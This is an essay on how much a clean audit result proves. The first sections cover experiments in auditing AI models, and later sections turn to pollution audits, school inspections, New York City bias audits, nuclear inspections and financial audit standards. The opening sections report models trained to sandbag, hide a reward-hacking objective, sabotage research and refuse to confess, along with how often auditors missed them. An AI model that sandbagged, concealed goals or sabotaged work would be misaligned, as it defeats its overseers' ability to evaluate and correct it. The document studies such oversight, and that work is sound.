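Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained models directly to underperform on tests, so the models had no need to reason about doing so. A model that decided to underperform for its own reasons might reveal this in its written reasoning. But it might also adapt to the auditors' methods, which the trained models could not do. It is therefore hard to say whether a detection rate measured on planted faults is too high or too low for natural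 ones.

### Human teams

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective involved reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the trainers wanted. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams that searched for the objective found it.

Four teams are too few to give a useful detection rate. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 19% to 99%. Still, if the fourth team had been auditing a real product, it might have written a clean report, and its client could not have told that report from one on a sound model. The game included no sound models, so it could not measure how often teams would raise false alarms.

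Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, ran a harder game that included benign models. A red team built five models. Two sandbagged on at least one test, and the other three were benign but had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might arouse suspicion. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity.

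The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers but cleared the other, and it wrongly flagged all three benign models, so the only model that passed the audit was a sandbagger. In a trial game where the red team made only a token effort, similar methods mostly worked, but the blue team still missed a sandbagger.

The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers, and the team identified the one it had missed. But this training sometimes improved the benign models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly worse than chance. Taylor and colleagues still recommend that developers use such training to remove any sandbagging. A rater could reasonably give more weight to a capability test that follows this training than to an auditor's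 opinion that a model isn't sandbagging.

The strength of a clean result as evidence also depends on the false alarm rate. If auditors flag a share d of faulty systems and a share f of sound ones, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is (1 − d)/(1 − f). If they flag 80% of both, the ratio is 1, so a clean result is no evidence that a system is sound, despite the high detection rate.

Anthropic had more success when it tested its own methods. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a light version of the company's pre-release audit. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. An automated agent tested these models and two benign ones, producing about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge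 the models without knowing which were which. He classified all five correctly.

The agent's summary reports identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage when it scored individual transcripts, but it left those flags out of its summaries for the other two models, whose average scores looked no worse than those of the benign models. Before accepting a clean summary of an automated audit, a rater should find out whether a person read the worst transcripts.

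Anthropic's auditor probably did so much better than AISI's blue team because the saboteurs were not trying to hide their sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their test, and list concealment and test recognition as the next things to study. The auditor's perfect score is therefore evidence only that it can catch overt faults.

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Redwood Research, also found poor detection of flaws planted in research records. Human auditors fully identified 17% of the flaws on average, and 48% of the flaws were not even partially identified by anyone.

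### Automated auditors

AI agents can repeat an auditing test many times, while human teams are expensive and cannot repeat a test once they know the answer. Anthropic gave an agent the hidden-goal challenge it had earlier given to human teams, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that the agent found the goal. Researchers need many more models with planted faults to learn how often agents succeed.

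Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. Some of the models flatter every user, for example, while others invent citations about AI safety or subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of an investigation, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any of them was right.

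Even under this generous rule, the agent succeeded in only 35.5% of investigations when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tool, which used a second AI model to generate varied inputs, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity generally helped less. One cut the success rate to 22.3% because it often made models produce false confessions of misbehaviour, which the agent then pursued. The agent also neglected some of its tools, and never used a simple text-completion tool in two-thirds of the investigations that offered one. Listing the access auditors had is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what they find with it.

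An average detection rate also hides large differences between faults. The chat-only agent found one fault, withholding information from users who might harm animals, in 60 of 64 investigations. It found another, deferring to users who were wrong, in only 17 of 64. When the agent could also read summaries of transcripts from a standard automated audit, it found the first fault less often (37 times) and the second more often (41 times). Overall success rates were fairly close, at 30.9% with the summaries and 35.5% without them. A rater who saw only those averages would not know that a clean result from the chat-only agent is good evidence that the first fault is absent but weak evidence that the second is.

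Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms on benign models. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) included benign models in its study of a check that AI companies could run when customers fine-tune a model on their own data. An auditing agent ran over 1,400 audits on eight harmful models and five benign ones, and gave a risk score from 0 to 10 in each audit. The company chooses how high a score raises an alarm, so it can catch more harmful models by accepting more false alarms. The table shows the share of audits of harmful models that raised an alarm.

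| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard benchmark of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Questions, training data and a benchmark it could adapt | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the data | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
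| All of these, plus the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

An agent that could only question the models missed nearly all the planted faults, so a clean result from it is very weak evidence that a model has none. The agent did much better when it could read the training data, because it then knew what to test for. Outside auditors who have only API access can't see that data.

Egler and colleagues' headline figure is the 56.2% detection rate in the bottom row. At that rate, a clean audit would lower a 30% suspicion to about 16%, by the formula for clean results with false alarms. But the rate depends on accepting a single false alarm, because each set of tools had only 100 audits of benign models and a 1% false-alarm rate means one audit. If the company will not tolerate that false alarm, detection falls to 6.2%. The agent in the fourth row, which had fewer tools, detected 45.3%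 with no false alarms, and that may be the safer figure to plan with.

Some of the false alarms may also have been correct, because researchers can't be sure that a model has no faults besides the ones they planted. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, and Egler and colleagues attribute part of the agent's error rate to its noticing this in models they had labelled benign. The other experiments had the same problem. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks their models had before any were planted, and one of Treutlein and colleagues' benign models gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor.

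### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Commercial auditors may have a reason not to find faults, unlike the auditors in these experiments, who had every reason to find them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied commercial auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories likely to pollute heavily must submit an audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, but measuring everything properly at a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

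The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system for two years. Under the reform, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers' readings.

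The back-checks gave the researchers an independent result to compare with the auditor's, as a planted fault would have, although nobody planted any pollution. Towards the end of the trial, the engineers also back-checked some industrial plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The pattern was most obvious for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. Auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the engineers found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were in a narrow band just below the limit, where they would show compliance without attracting attention. For the engineers, the share was 19%.

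These figures give something like a detection probability. Across all pollutants, the engineers found that 44% of readings were over the limit and the auditors reported about 16%, so roughly a third of violations reached the regulator. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, which by the same calculation means auditors then reported about 86% of violations.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the reform. Their incentives, rather than their skill or equipment, therefore explain their clean reports under the old system. More training or more access would probably have changed little.

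In response, the plants cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the drop at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. A rater who counted violations would have missed most of the improvement.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the pay incentive mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. J-PAL, the research network to which they belong, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

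Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other industries, but AI companies that choose and pay their own auditors create the same conflict of interest. A rater should find out who chose the auditor and whether the fee could have covered the work. Planted faults might also help. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. Auditors who invent results would fail this test, as would those who search poorly, provided they cannot tell it from the rest of the job.

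### Base rates and faults nobody planted

Experimenters choose how many of their models are faulty. The proportion was two in five in AISI's game, three in five in Anthropic's test, eight in 13 in the study by Egler and colleagues, and all 56 in AuditBench. So these proportions don't estimate the base rate, which is how common such faults are in real systems.

Suppose Egler and colleagues' agent screened 100,000 fine-tuned models, of which 100 were harmful. At the rates in their headline result, it would catch 56 of the harmful models, clear the other 44, and raise 999 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 19 would be correct, whereas almost every alarm in the experiment was. A cleared model would have less than a 0.05% chance of being harmful, but mainly because so few of the models screened were harmful. If half of the 100,000 were harmful, the same agent would clear 21,900 harmful models,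 and a cleared model would have a 31% chance of being harmful.

The experiments also cannot measure how often auditors detect kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant. The agent's success varied so much among the 14 behaviours in AuditBench that there is little basis for predicting its success on a fifteenth. Even changing how the same behaviours were planted made a large difference. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on models with the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest group of models and 22.2% of the hardest, which had the stronger training. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 additional tools gave worse results than chat alone.

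Experimenters can reduce the problem by letting people who did not build the tools choose the faults, as AISI did with its red team. But those people can also plant only the faults they think of. A rating that relies on such an experiment should list the kinds of fault that auditors searched for and how often they found each one, because the detection probability for any other kind is still a guess.

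## Repeat inspections and accident inquiries: what lay behind clean records

Researchers can plant faults in an experiment to see which ones auditors miss. For real schools, reactors and companies, the nearest substitute is a second inspection. If it finds a fault in an organisation with a clean record, either the first inspector missed the fault or it developed later. It is often hard to tell which. Second inspectors also rarely choose their cases at random.

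### Schools exempt from inspection

Until September 2024, England's school inspectorate, Ofsted, gave state schools one of four overall grades: outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. From 2012 to 2020, the government exempted outstanding primary and secondary schools from routine inspection to reduce the burden on them. Ofsted could inspect an exempt school only if the school changed significantly or if evidence such as complaints or performance data raised concerns. A school that nobody inspected stayed outstanding, so the policy in effect set a favourable default for thousands of schools.

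Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022) reports that 3,400 schools were rated outstanding when the exemption ended. About 1,400 of them (41%) had kept the grade for all eight years of the exemption without an inspection. Inspectors had last graded 43% of the 3,400 at least ten years earlier, and many of the 3,400 had changed their head teacher and governors since their last grading.

Normal inspections resumed in September 2021, and Ofsted began with the schools that had waited longest. Over the next school year it carried out graded inspections of 371 formerly exempt schools, on average more than 13 years after their previous inspection. Only 17% were still outstanding, while 62% dropped to good and 21% fell to one of the two lowest grades.

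Ofsted had assessed the risk at these schools many times and never found the data worrying enough to send inspectors, so each assessment was a kind of clean result. When risk assessments did lead to an inspection of an outstanding school during the exemption, the school lost its grade 71% of the time. But 83% of the schools inspected in 2021/22 lost it too, after years in which their data had not prompted an inspection. If the two figures were comparable, the absence of worrying data would have been no evidence that a school was still outstanding. They come from different years and largely different inspection rules, so the comparison is only suggestive.

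The change of rules could also explain much of the 83%. Ofsted's new framework in 2019 put more emphasis on the curriculum and, according to Whittaker's *More ‘outstanding’ schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?*, set a higher bar for the top grade. Inspectors had not graded 82% of the exempt schools under either this framework or its predecessor. For about a fifth of the schools, the last graded inspection was one of the lighter visits Ofsted made between 2006 and 2009. Some schools may therefore have lost the grade without getting worse, because they would never have met the new standard.

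Schools were already losing the outstanding grade at a high rate before the new framework. Whittaker reports in *Twofold rise in secondaries losing outstanding rating under Ofsted clampdown* that 86% of the outstanding primary schools inspected in 2018/19 lost the grade, as did 75% of the secondaries. Ofsted had mostly picked these schools because something looked wrong, so they are not representative of all outstanding schools. Only 38% of the outstanding secondaries inspected a year earlier had lost the grade, which suggests that these rates depend heavily on which schools inspectors visit and how strict the inspectors are.

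Selection matters for the 2021/22 figures too, because the schools that had gone longest without inspection may have declined the most. In the same year Ofsted made shorter, ungraded visits to 130 exempt schools, most of which it had graded since September 2015. Inspectors had no concerns about the grade at 41% of these schools, while 17% of the longest-uninspected group kept their grade. But an ungraded visit is a less thorough test, and the more recently graded schools had also earned their grades under a more modern standard.

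Later inspections went better. Ofsted's *Main findings* (2024) reports that 21% of outstanding schools kept the grade at a graded inspection in 2022/23 and 39% did in 2023/24, counting a few types of school that were never exempt. Ofsted told Whittaker that there was "no clear reason" for the rise. John Jerrim, an education researcher, thought it might have happened because the schools that had gone longest without inspection were inspected first. Others suggested that schools had learned what the new framework rewarded, or that inspectors had become reluctant to downgrade schools after a coroner ruled that an inspection had contributed to a head teacher's death. If that last explanation is right, the rise may reflect a change in the inspectors more than in the schools.

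The best available comparison covers schools visited in the same year under the same framework. In 2023/24 Ofsted made ungraded visits to 362 outstanding schools, about half of which had been exempt from inspection. Inspectors doubted the grade at 38% of the formerly exempt schools and 26% of the others. The others were nurseries, special schools and schools for pupils outside mainstream education, so some of the gap may come from the type of school. But if the exemption explains most of the gap, going without inspection made the grade moderately less reliable, a much smaller effect than the 83% suggests.

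After 13 years, parents could not rely on an outstanding grade to mean that inspectors would still call the school outstanding, but 79% of the schools were still at least good. An old favourable rating can therefore help rule out serious trouble even when it is no longer a reliable sign of excellence. Anyone who keeps such a rating in force should print its date and the standard that inspectors used.

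### Bias audits in New York City

Schools can change a lot in 13 years. In New York, two public bodies examined the same documents, so time explains much less of the difference between their results.

Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers in New York City that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Each year they must have an independent auditor compare how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and they must post a summary of the results online. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

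In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published an audit of the department's work. The department had reviewed the posted bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting.

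If all 17 were real violations and included the one the department had found, its chance of detecting a violation was about 6%. At that rate, a clean review of a company would lower a 30% estimated probability of a violation only to about 29%. The detection rate could be higher, because the Comptroller called the violations only potential, and the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The department also declined to fully investigate all of them, so the number of real violations is unknown.

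The department missed these problems even though the companies had posted the documents. It had a formal workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but the Comptroller found that it used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law. A rater who considered only what the reviewers could see would have rated the 31 clean results highly. The rater would have needed the reviewers' working papers to learn how little those results showed.

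The department relied mainly on complaints to find other violations, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested this channel by calling the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. If genuine calls failed at the same rate, independently of one another, there was a 24% chance (0.75⁵) that none of five complaints would reach the department. Job seekers also can't complain about an automated tool unless they realise it has assessed them. The department agreed to improve how it handles complaints but declined to study why there were so few.

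Both reviews of the 32 companies left out employers that had posted nothing, because the companies came from lists of employers with published bias audits. Researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled the lists. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers, whether or not they were known to have published an audit. The students found 18 bias audits and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants.

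The other 373 employers may or may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of human staff. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each largely decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer with no posted audit may use no such tool, may have judged its tool to be outside the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have withheld an unflattering audit, or posted its audit on a page that the students didn't find.

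The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside can tell whether an employer has complied. Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but they cannot work out how many do not. Until somebody finds out which employers use the tools, raters cannot justify counting a missing audit for or against an employer. For an AI lab, the equivalent first step is a complete list of its models and internal uses.

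The same discretion affects how to interpret the published audits, nearly all of which reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, and under a US employment rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The law sets no minimum, but publishing a low ratio could invite a lawsuit that costs far more than the fine for not publishing.

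Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 70 get good ratios and 30 get bad ones. If 90% of the employers with good ratios publish and only 10% of those with bad ratios do, the public will see 63 good audits and three bad ones. Over 95% of the published audits would be good, compared with 70% of all the audits. These publication rates are invented, and the real published audits may be good because the tools are fair. Later counts did not resolve whether fair tools or selective publication explains the good results. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to November 2024 and found 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

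### Estimating missed violations by comparing inspectors

Sending a second team everywhere is expensive. The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a way to estimate missed violations from the records of ordinary inspections, using the fact that some inspectors find more than others. He set out the general method in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990).

An inspector records a violation only if there is one and he or she detects it. If v is the chance of a violation and d is the detection probability, the chance of a recorded violation is

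v × d

A low rate of recorded violations could therefore mean good plants or poor inspectors, and one inspector's record cannot show which. Feinstein uses one equation for the chance of a violation, which depends on features of the plant such as its age, and another for the chance of detection, which depends on the inspector. A statistical program then fits both equations to all the inspections together.

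Suppose two inspectors visit similar plants. The stricter one records violations on 30% of visits and the milder one on 15%. Since the plants are alike, the milder inspector must be missing at least half of the violations. The number that both inspectors miss depends on how good the stricter one is.

| Stricter inspector's detection probability | True rate of violations | Milder inspector's detection probability | Chance of a violation after a clean result from the milder inspector |
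|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 50% | 18% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 41% |

Both rows fit the records equally well. Comparing inspectors shows how they rank against each other, but estimating the total number of missed violations also requires assuming either that the best inspectors miss nothing or that the two equations have a particular mathematical form. If every inspector has the same blind spot, the comparison cannot reveal it. The method also goes wrong if managers send their strictest inspectors to the most troubled plants and the first equation does not account for the trouble, because violations that were more common there will be mistaken for the result of stricter inspection.

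Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, applied this approach to more than 1,000 inspections by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). His models allowed for violations that persist from one inspection to the next, which is useful because a violation that predates the last inspection is one that the inspector missed. He used them to rank plants by their tendency to commit violations, compare inspectors' detection rates, and study whether undetected violations were related to "abnormal occurrences", the NRC's term for significant safety events. Such a ranking can differ from one based on recorded violations, because a plant that breaks more rules may have fewer violations recorded if its inspector is lenient.

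Nuclear inspectors can also differ in what they write down. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted in 2013 that NRC staff have to use professional judgement to decide whether a concern identified during an inspection is a finding or violation. A clean record therefore doesn't show whether an inspector missed a problem or saw it and considered it too minor to record.

Feinstein later studied tax inspectors, who seldom find either everything or nothing, so *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and its Detection* (1991) estimated the fraction of each taxpayer's evasion that the examiner detected. *Approaches for Estimating Noncompliance* (1999) lists this statistical method alongside an alternative, which is to examine a small sample very thoroughly, as the engineers who repeated pollution readings in Gujarat did. Where thorough examination is practical, it is usually more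 convincing because it depends less on the form of an equation.

For AI labs, the thorough sample is also more practical at present. If each frontier developer keeps its own auditor for years, nobody can tell whether a clean record reflects a careful lab or a lenient auditor. Rotating auditors among the labs at random would start to produce the data that Feinstein's method needs, but with only a few labs, collecting enough would take a long time.

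### How an inspector's schedule changes the result

The same inspector does not always search equally hard. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food safety inspections of restaurants and similar businesses. Inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations at each successive inspection of the day, and 5.07% fewer when an inspection might keep them at work past their usual hours. Further analysis indicated that they were not simply saving cleaner places for later.

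At those rates, an inspector on the fifth visit of the day who is about to run late would cite about 16% fewer violations than on the first. For a restaurant where a fresh inspector would cite two violations on average, the chance of a clean report would rise from about 14% to 19%, if citations follow the usual statistical pattern for counts of independent events. This effect is much smaller than the gap between the two reviews in New York, but it has nothing to do with conditions at the restaurant.

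Each additional violation an inspector cited at one establishment also raised the number cited at the next by 1.51%. Ibanez and Toffel suggest that a dirty kitchen makes inspectors expect worse of the next one. They found that inspectors became stricter after visiting a place that had deteriorated, but not more lenient after visiting one that had improved.

The published version of *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* estimates that food inspectors would detect 11% more violations if time of day had no effect and the effect of the previous visit doubled. Limiting the number of inspections per day is simpler than doubling the second effect, which would mean scheduling more visits straight after bad ones. Someone who reads hundreds of AI transcripts in one sitting may tire in a similar way, though nobody has shown that the food inspectors' percentages apply to reading transcripts. Auditors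 could check for fatigue by reading transcripts in random order and comparing how many they flag early and late in the day.

### Davis-Besse and Nimrod

Accident investigators can work out in detail why a particular clean record was wrong. A well-known example is the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. During a refuelling shutdown in the spring of 2000, someone photographed streams of rust running down the lid of the reactor vessel. The owner assumed that water was leaking onto the lid from above and restarted the reactor. In 2002 workers found a football-sized hole in the lid, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Inspections*. Cooling water containing boric acid had been leaking from inside the vessel and eating through the metal. The NRC fined the owner more than $5 million for violations that included mishandling the 2000 inspections.

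The people who inspected the lid in 2000 already had the evidence, so more coverage would not have helped unless someone had also questioned the explanation. Congressional auditors concluded in 2004 that the NRC had inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions because it considered the owner a good performer. The owner's good reputation lowered the detection probability, and fewer findings then helped preserve that reputation. Ofsted's exemption deliberately created the same loop.

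The Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, had a long service record rather than a regulator's rating. In September 2006, one caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod, a documented argument that the aircraft was acceptably safe to operate. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger of fuel igniting on a hot air duct. BAE Systems had also left many hazards unresolved and had not made this clear to its customer.

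Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. The people doing the work let their prior belief that the aircraft was safe determine how hard they looked. Anyone who then added the safety case to the 30 years as new evidence was counting those years twice. An AI auditor who goes easy on a lab because earlier audits were clean would make the same mistake.

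Both cases involved an old fault, which is not unusual. In a report on safety at US nuclear plants in 2012, the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear regulation, found that many of that year's near-misses involved problems that had existed for years, sometimes decades. The plants' own tests and inspections should have caught them. In another report, the group said that internal auditors at the plants it monitored had identified no problems, although the plants had reported problems caused by workers' mistakes and poor procedures.

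The group recommended that the NRC check, for every violation it discovers after a near-miss, whether its routine inspections could and should have found it earlier. Learning from failures this way takes little effort, and it suits AI evaluations particularly well because they leave logs. A second team can reread last year's transcripts with better tools, whereas a school inspector can't go back to see a school as it was in 2009. AISI began rechecking its past evaluations after the incident in its hacking test, which gave it a chance to measure how much its earlier monitoring had missed. Even a search that finds nothing would be informative if AISI also reported how often the new method catches known incidents.

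### What good ratings predict

We cannot learn from accident cases how often clean records are wrong, because nobody holds an inquiry into a plant that had good ratings and ran safely for another 20 years. Warning signs also look clearer to people who know the outcome than they did at the time. Rust on a reactor lid, for example, seems more serious to someone who knows that the lid had a hole in it.

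Even a complete list of accidents would mislead without a count of the organisations that had none. Suppose regulators rate 900 plants as good and 100 as poor, and 1% of the good plants and 5% of the poor ones have a serious accident. That makes nine accidents at good plants and five at poor ones. A newspaper could truthfully report that most accidents happened at plants with good ratings, even though plants with poor ratings were five times as likely to have one.

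To find out whether good ratings predict good outcomes, we have to follow organisations with both good and bad ratings. Ofsted publishes the results of graded inspections broken down by each school's previous grade. These are the figures for 2023/24.

| Previous grade | Graded inspections | Outstanding | Good | Below good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | 1,214 | 39% | 55% | 6% |
| Good | 1,670 | 9% | 69% | 22% |
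| Requires improvement | 720 | 2% | 77% | 21% |
| Inadequate | 288 | 5% | 70% | 25% |

The top grade predicted better results at the next inspection. Schools that had been outstanding were more than four times as likely as formerly good schools to be outstanding at the new inspection, and much less likely to fall below good. The same was true in 2021/22, the year of the mass downgrades, when 77% of formerly outstanding schools were rated at least good, compared with 61% of formerly good ones. Inspectors applied the same framework to both groups in each year, so the new standard cannot explain the difference.

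The other three grades seem to have predicted almost nothing, but this is partly because of how Ofsted selects schools for graded inspections. Most good schools receive only an ungraded visit. Ofsted gives some of them a graded inspection because its data or an earlier visit raised concerns, so the good schools in the table are probably worse than the average good school. In 2023/24 Ofsted also made 2,300 ungraded visits to good schools and had concerns about the grade at only 8%. If we include the ungraded visits for both groups, about 95% of the outstanding schools were still at least good, compared with between 86% and 91% of the good schools, depending on how many of the concerns were justified. This reduces the top grade's advantage from 16 percentage points to between five and nine.

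Weak schools also had more chances to improve, because Ofsted inspected them more often and made monitoring visits. A low grade may therefore have helped bring about the better result that followed. A rating that prompts improvements will look like a poor predictor, even if it was correct when inspectors gave it.

Predicting a school's later grade is also an easier test of inspections than predicting accidents, because the same inspectorate awards the later grade. If inspectors miss the same weakness on both visits, the first grade will appear to have predicted the school's quality well. To show that a favourable rating of an AI lab means a lower risk of harm, researchers would need to compare ratings with outcomes the raters do not control, such as incidents discovered by outsiders, and to include the labs where nothing went wrong.

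## How professional auditors word a clean result

Financial auditors also report on organisations they have only partly examined. They must match the wording of each conclusion to the work they did, and say so when they don't have enough evidence. The main rules are in *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards are followed by auditors in many countries. National regulators update their own editions, most recently IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026).

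### Choosing an opinion

An auditor who finds nothing seriously wrong gives an unmodified opinion, which states that the accounts present the company's finances fairly in all material respects. The standard's three alternatives are a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion and a disclaimer of opinion.

To choose between them, the auditor first asks whether there is sufficient appropriate evidence, meaning enough relevant and reliable evidence. The auditor needs this to conclude whether the accounts are wrong, and without it knows only that they may be. The auditor then judges whether the actual or possible error is material, meaning large enough to influence people who rely on the accounts.

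If an effect on the accounts is material, the auditor asks whether it is also pervasive. An effect is pervasive if it spreads beyond specific items, could represent a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns disclosures essential to understanding them.

| What the auditor knows | Not material | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain an error | Unmodified | Qualified | Adverse |
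| The accounts may contain an error, but evidence is missing | Unmodified | Qualified | Disclaimer |

Suppose a company has assets of £100 million, and its auditor treats an error of £1 million as material. The company appointed the auditor too late to watch the annual stock count, and there is no other way to check the stock. If the stock figure could be wrong by at most £200,000, the opinion stays unmodified. If it could be wrong by £8 million, the auditor would probably qualify the opinion, and if it could be wrong by £70 million, the auditor would probably disclaim an opinion. An auditor who attended the count and found £70 million of stock missing would give an adverse opinion, unless the company corrected its accounts. Auditors have to use their judgement in such cases, because the standard sets no percentage at which an effect becomes pervasive.

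The two qualified opinions in the table have the same heading but different causes. When auditors have found an error, they write that the accounts are fair "except for the effects of" the matter. When evidence is missing, they write "except for the possible effects of" it. Recording only the word "qualified" would lose this distinction, so a rating scheme for AI labs should use different labels for an area with a known fault and an area that the auditors could not examine.

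### What a disclaimer means

An auditor who disclaims an opinion has reached no conclusion about the accounts, which could be flawless or fraudulent. A disclaimer therefore doesn't rank between a qualified and an adverse opinion. The auditor must state that he or she does not express an opinion, and cannot describe the accounts as audited. The report uses the phrase "was engaged to audit" instead.

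Auditors must also explain why they could not get the evidence, and the reason can be informative. The IAASB distinguishes three causes: circumstances beyond the company's control, such as the destruction of its records; the nature or timing of the auditor's work; and limits that management imposes. Each counts as a scope limitation only if the auditor cannot get the evidence another way.

Suppose a rater thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab has a serious fault. If a flood destroys the lab's records, the rater has no reason to change that estimate, because floods are as likely at sound labs as at faulty ones. Now suppose that 40% of faulty labs would refuse an auditor access to their records, but only 10% of sound labs would. A refusal then raises the estimate from 30% to 63%. Both audits could end in a disclaimer, so if a rating scheme published the disclaimer without the reason, readers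 could not tell the more worrying case from the other.

When managers restrict an audit already under way, the auditor must ask them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor takes the matter to those who oversee the managers, usually the board, and looks for other evidence. If evidence is still missing and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor must withdraw where the law and circumstances allow it, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. The refusal may also lead the auditor to reassess the risk of fraud.

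A company can also cause a scope limitation without refusing anything. In one of the IAASB's examples, the company's internal controls don't work, and checking individual transactions would not provide enough evidence by itself. An AI lab with unreliable logs could put its auditor in the same position, because the auditor could read every log and still not know what the lab's systems had done.

The standard also prevents companies from using parts of a disclaimer as an endorsement. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole cannot give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report. Normally the auditor must also leave out the section on key audit matters, which discusses the most significant areas of the audit, because it could make the accounts seem more credible than they are. But the auditor must still disclose any other serious problems they know about.

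The ban on partial clean opinions, if applied strictly, would stop a rating scheme from scoring four areas of a lab's work while disclaiming an opinion on the lab as a whole. But the standard allows an auditor to give a clean opinion on a company's year-end financial position and disclaim one on the year's results, because the auditor still hasn't disclaimed an opinion on the financial statements as a whole. A scheme that rates each area separately could similarly justify withholding one score, as long as it doesn't also publish an overall score that appears to cover every area.

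### Reasonable and limited assurance

An unmodified opinion on a company's annual accounts gives reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. To provide it, auditors work out where serious errors are most likely and test those areas. They may count stock, ask banks to confirm balances, trace payments to invoices and check whether the company's controls work.

Limited assurance requires much less work. In a review of accounts, the auditor mainly questions managers and checks whether the figures are plausible. If reported sales rose by 40% while deliveries stayed flat, the auditor would ask why, but would probably miss a forged invoice that fitted the usual pattern. After a clean review, the auditor therefore words the conclusion negatively, stating that nothing has come to their attention to suggest the accounts are materially wrong.

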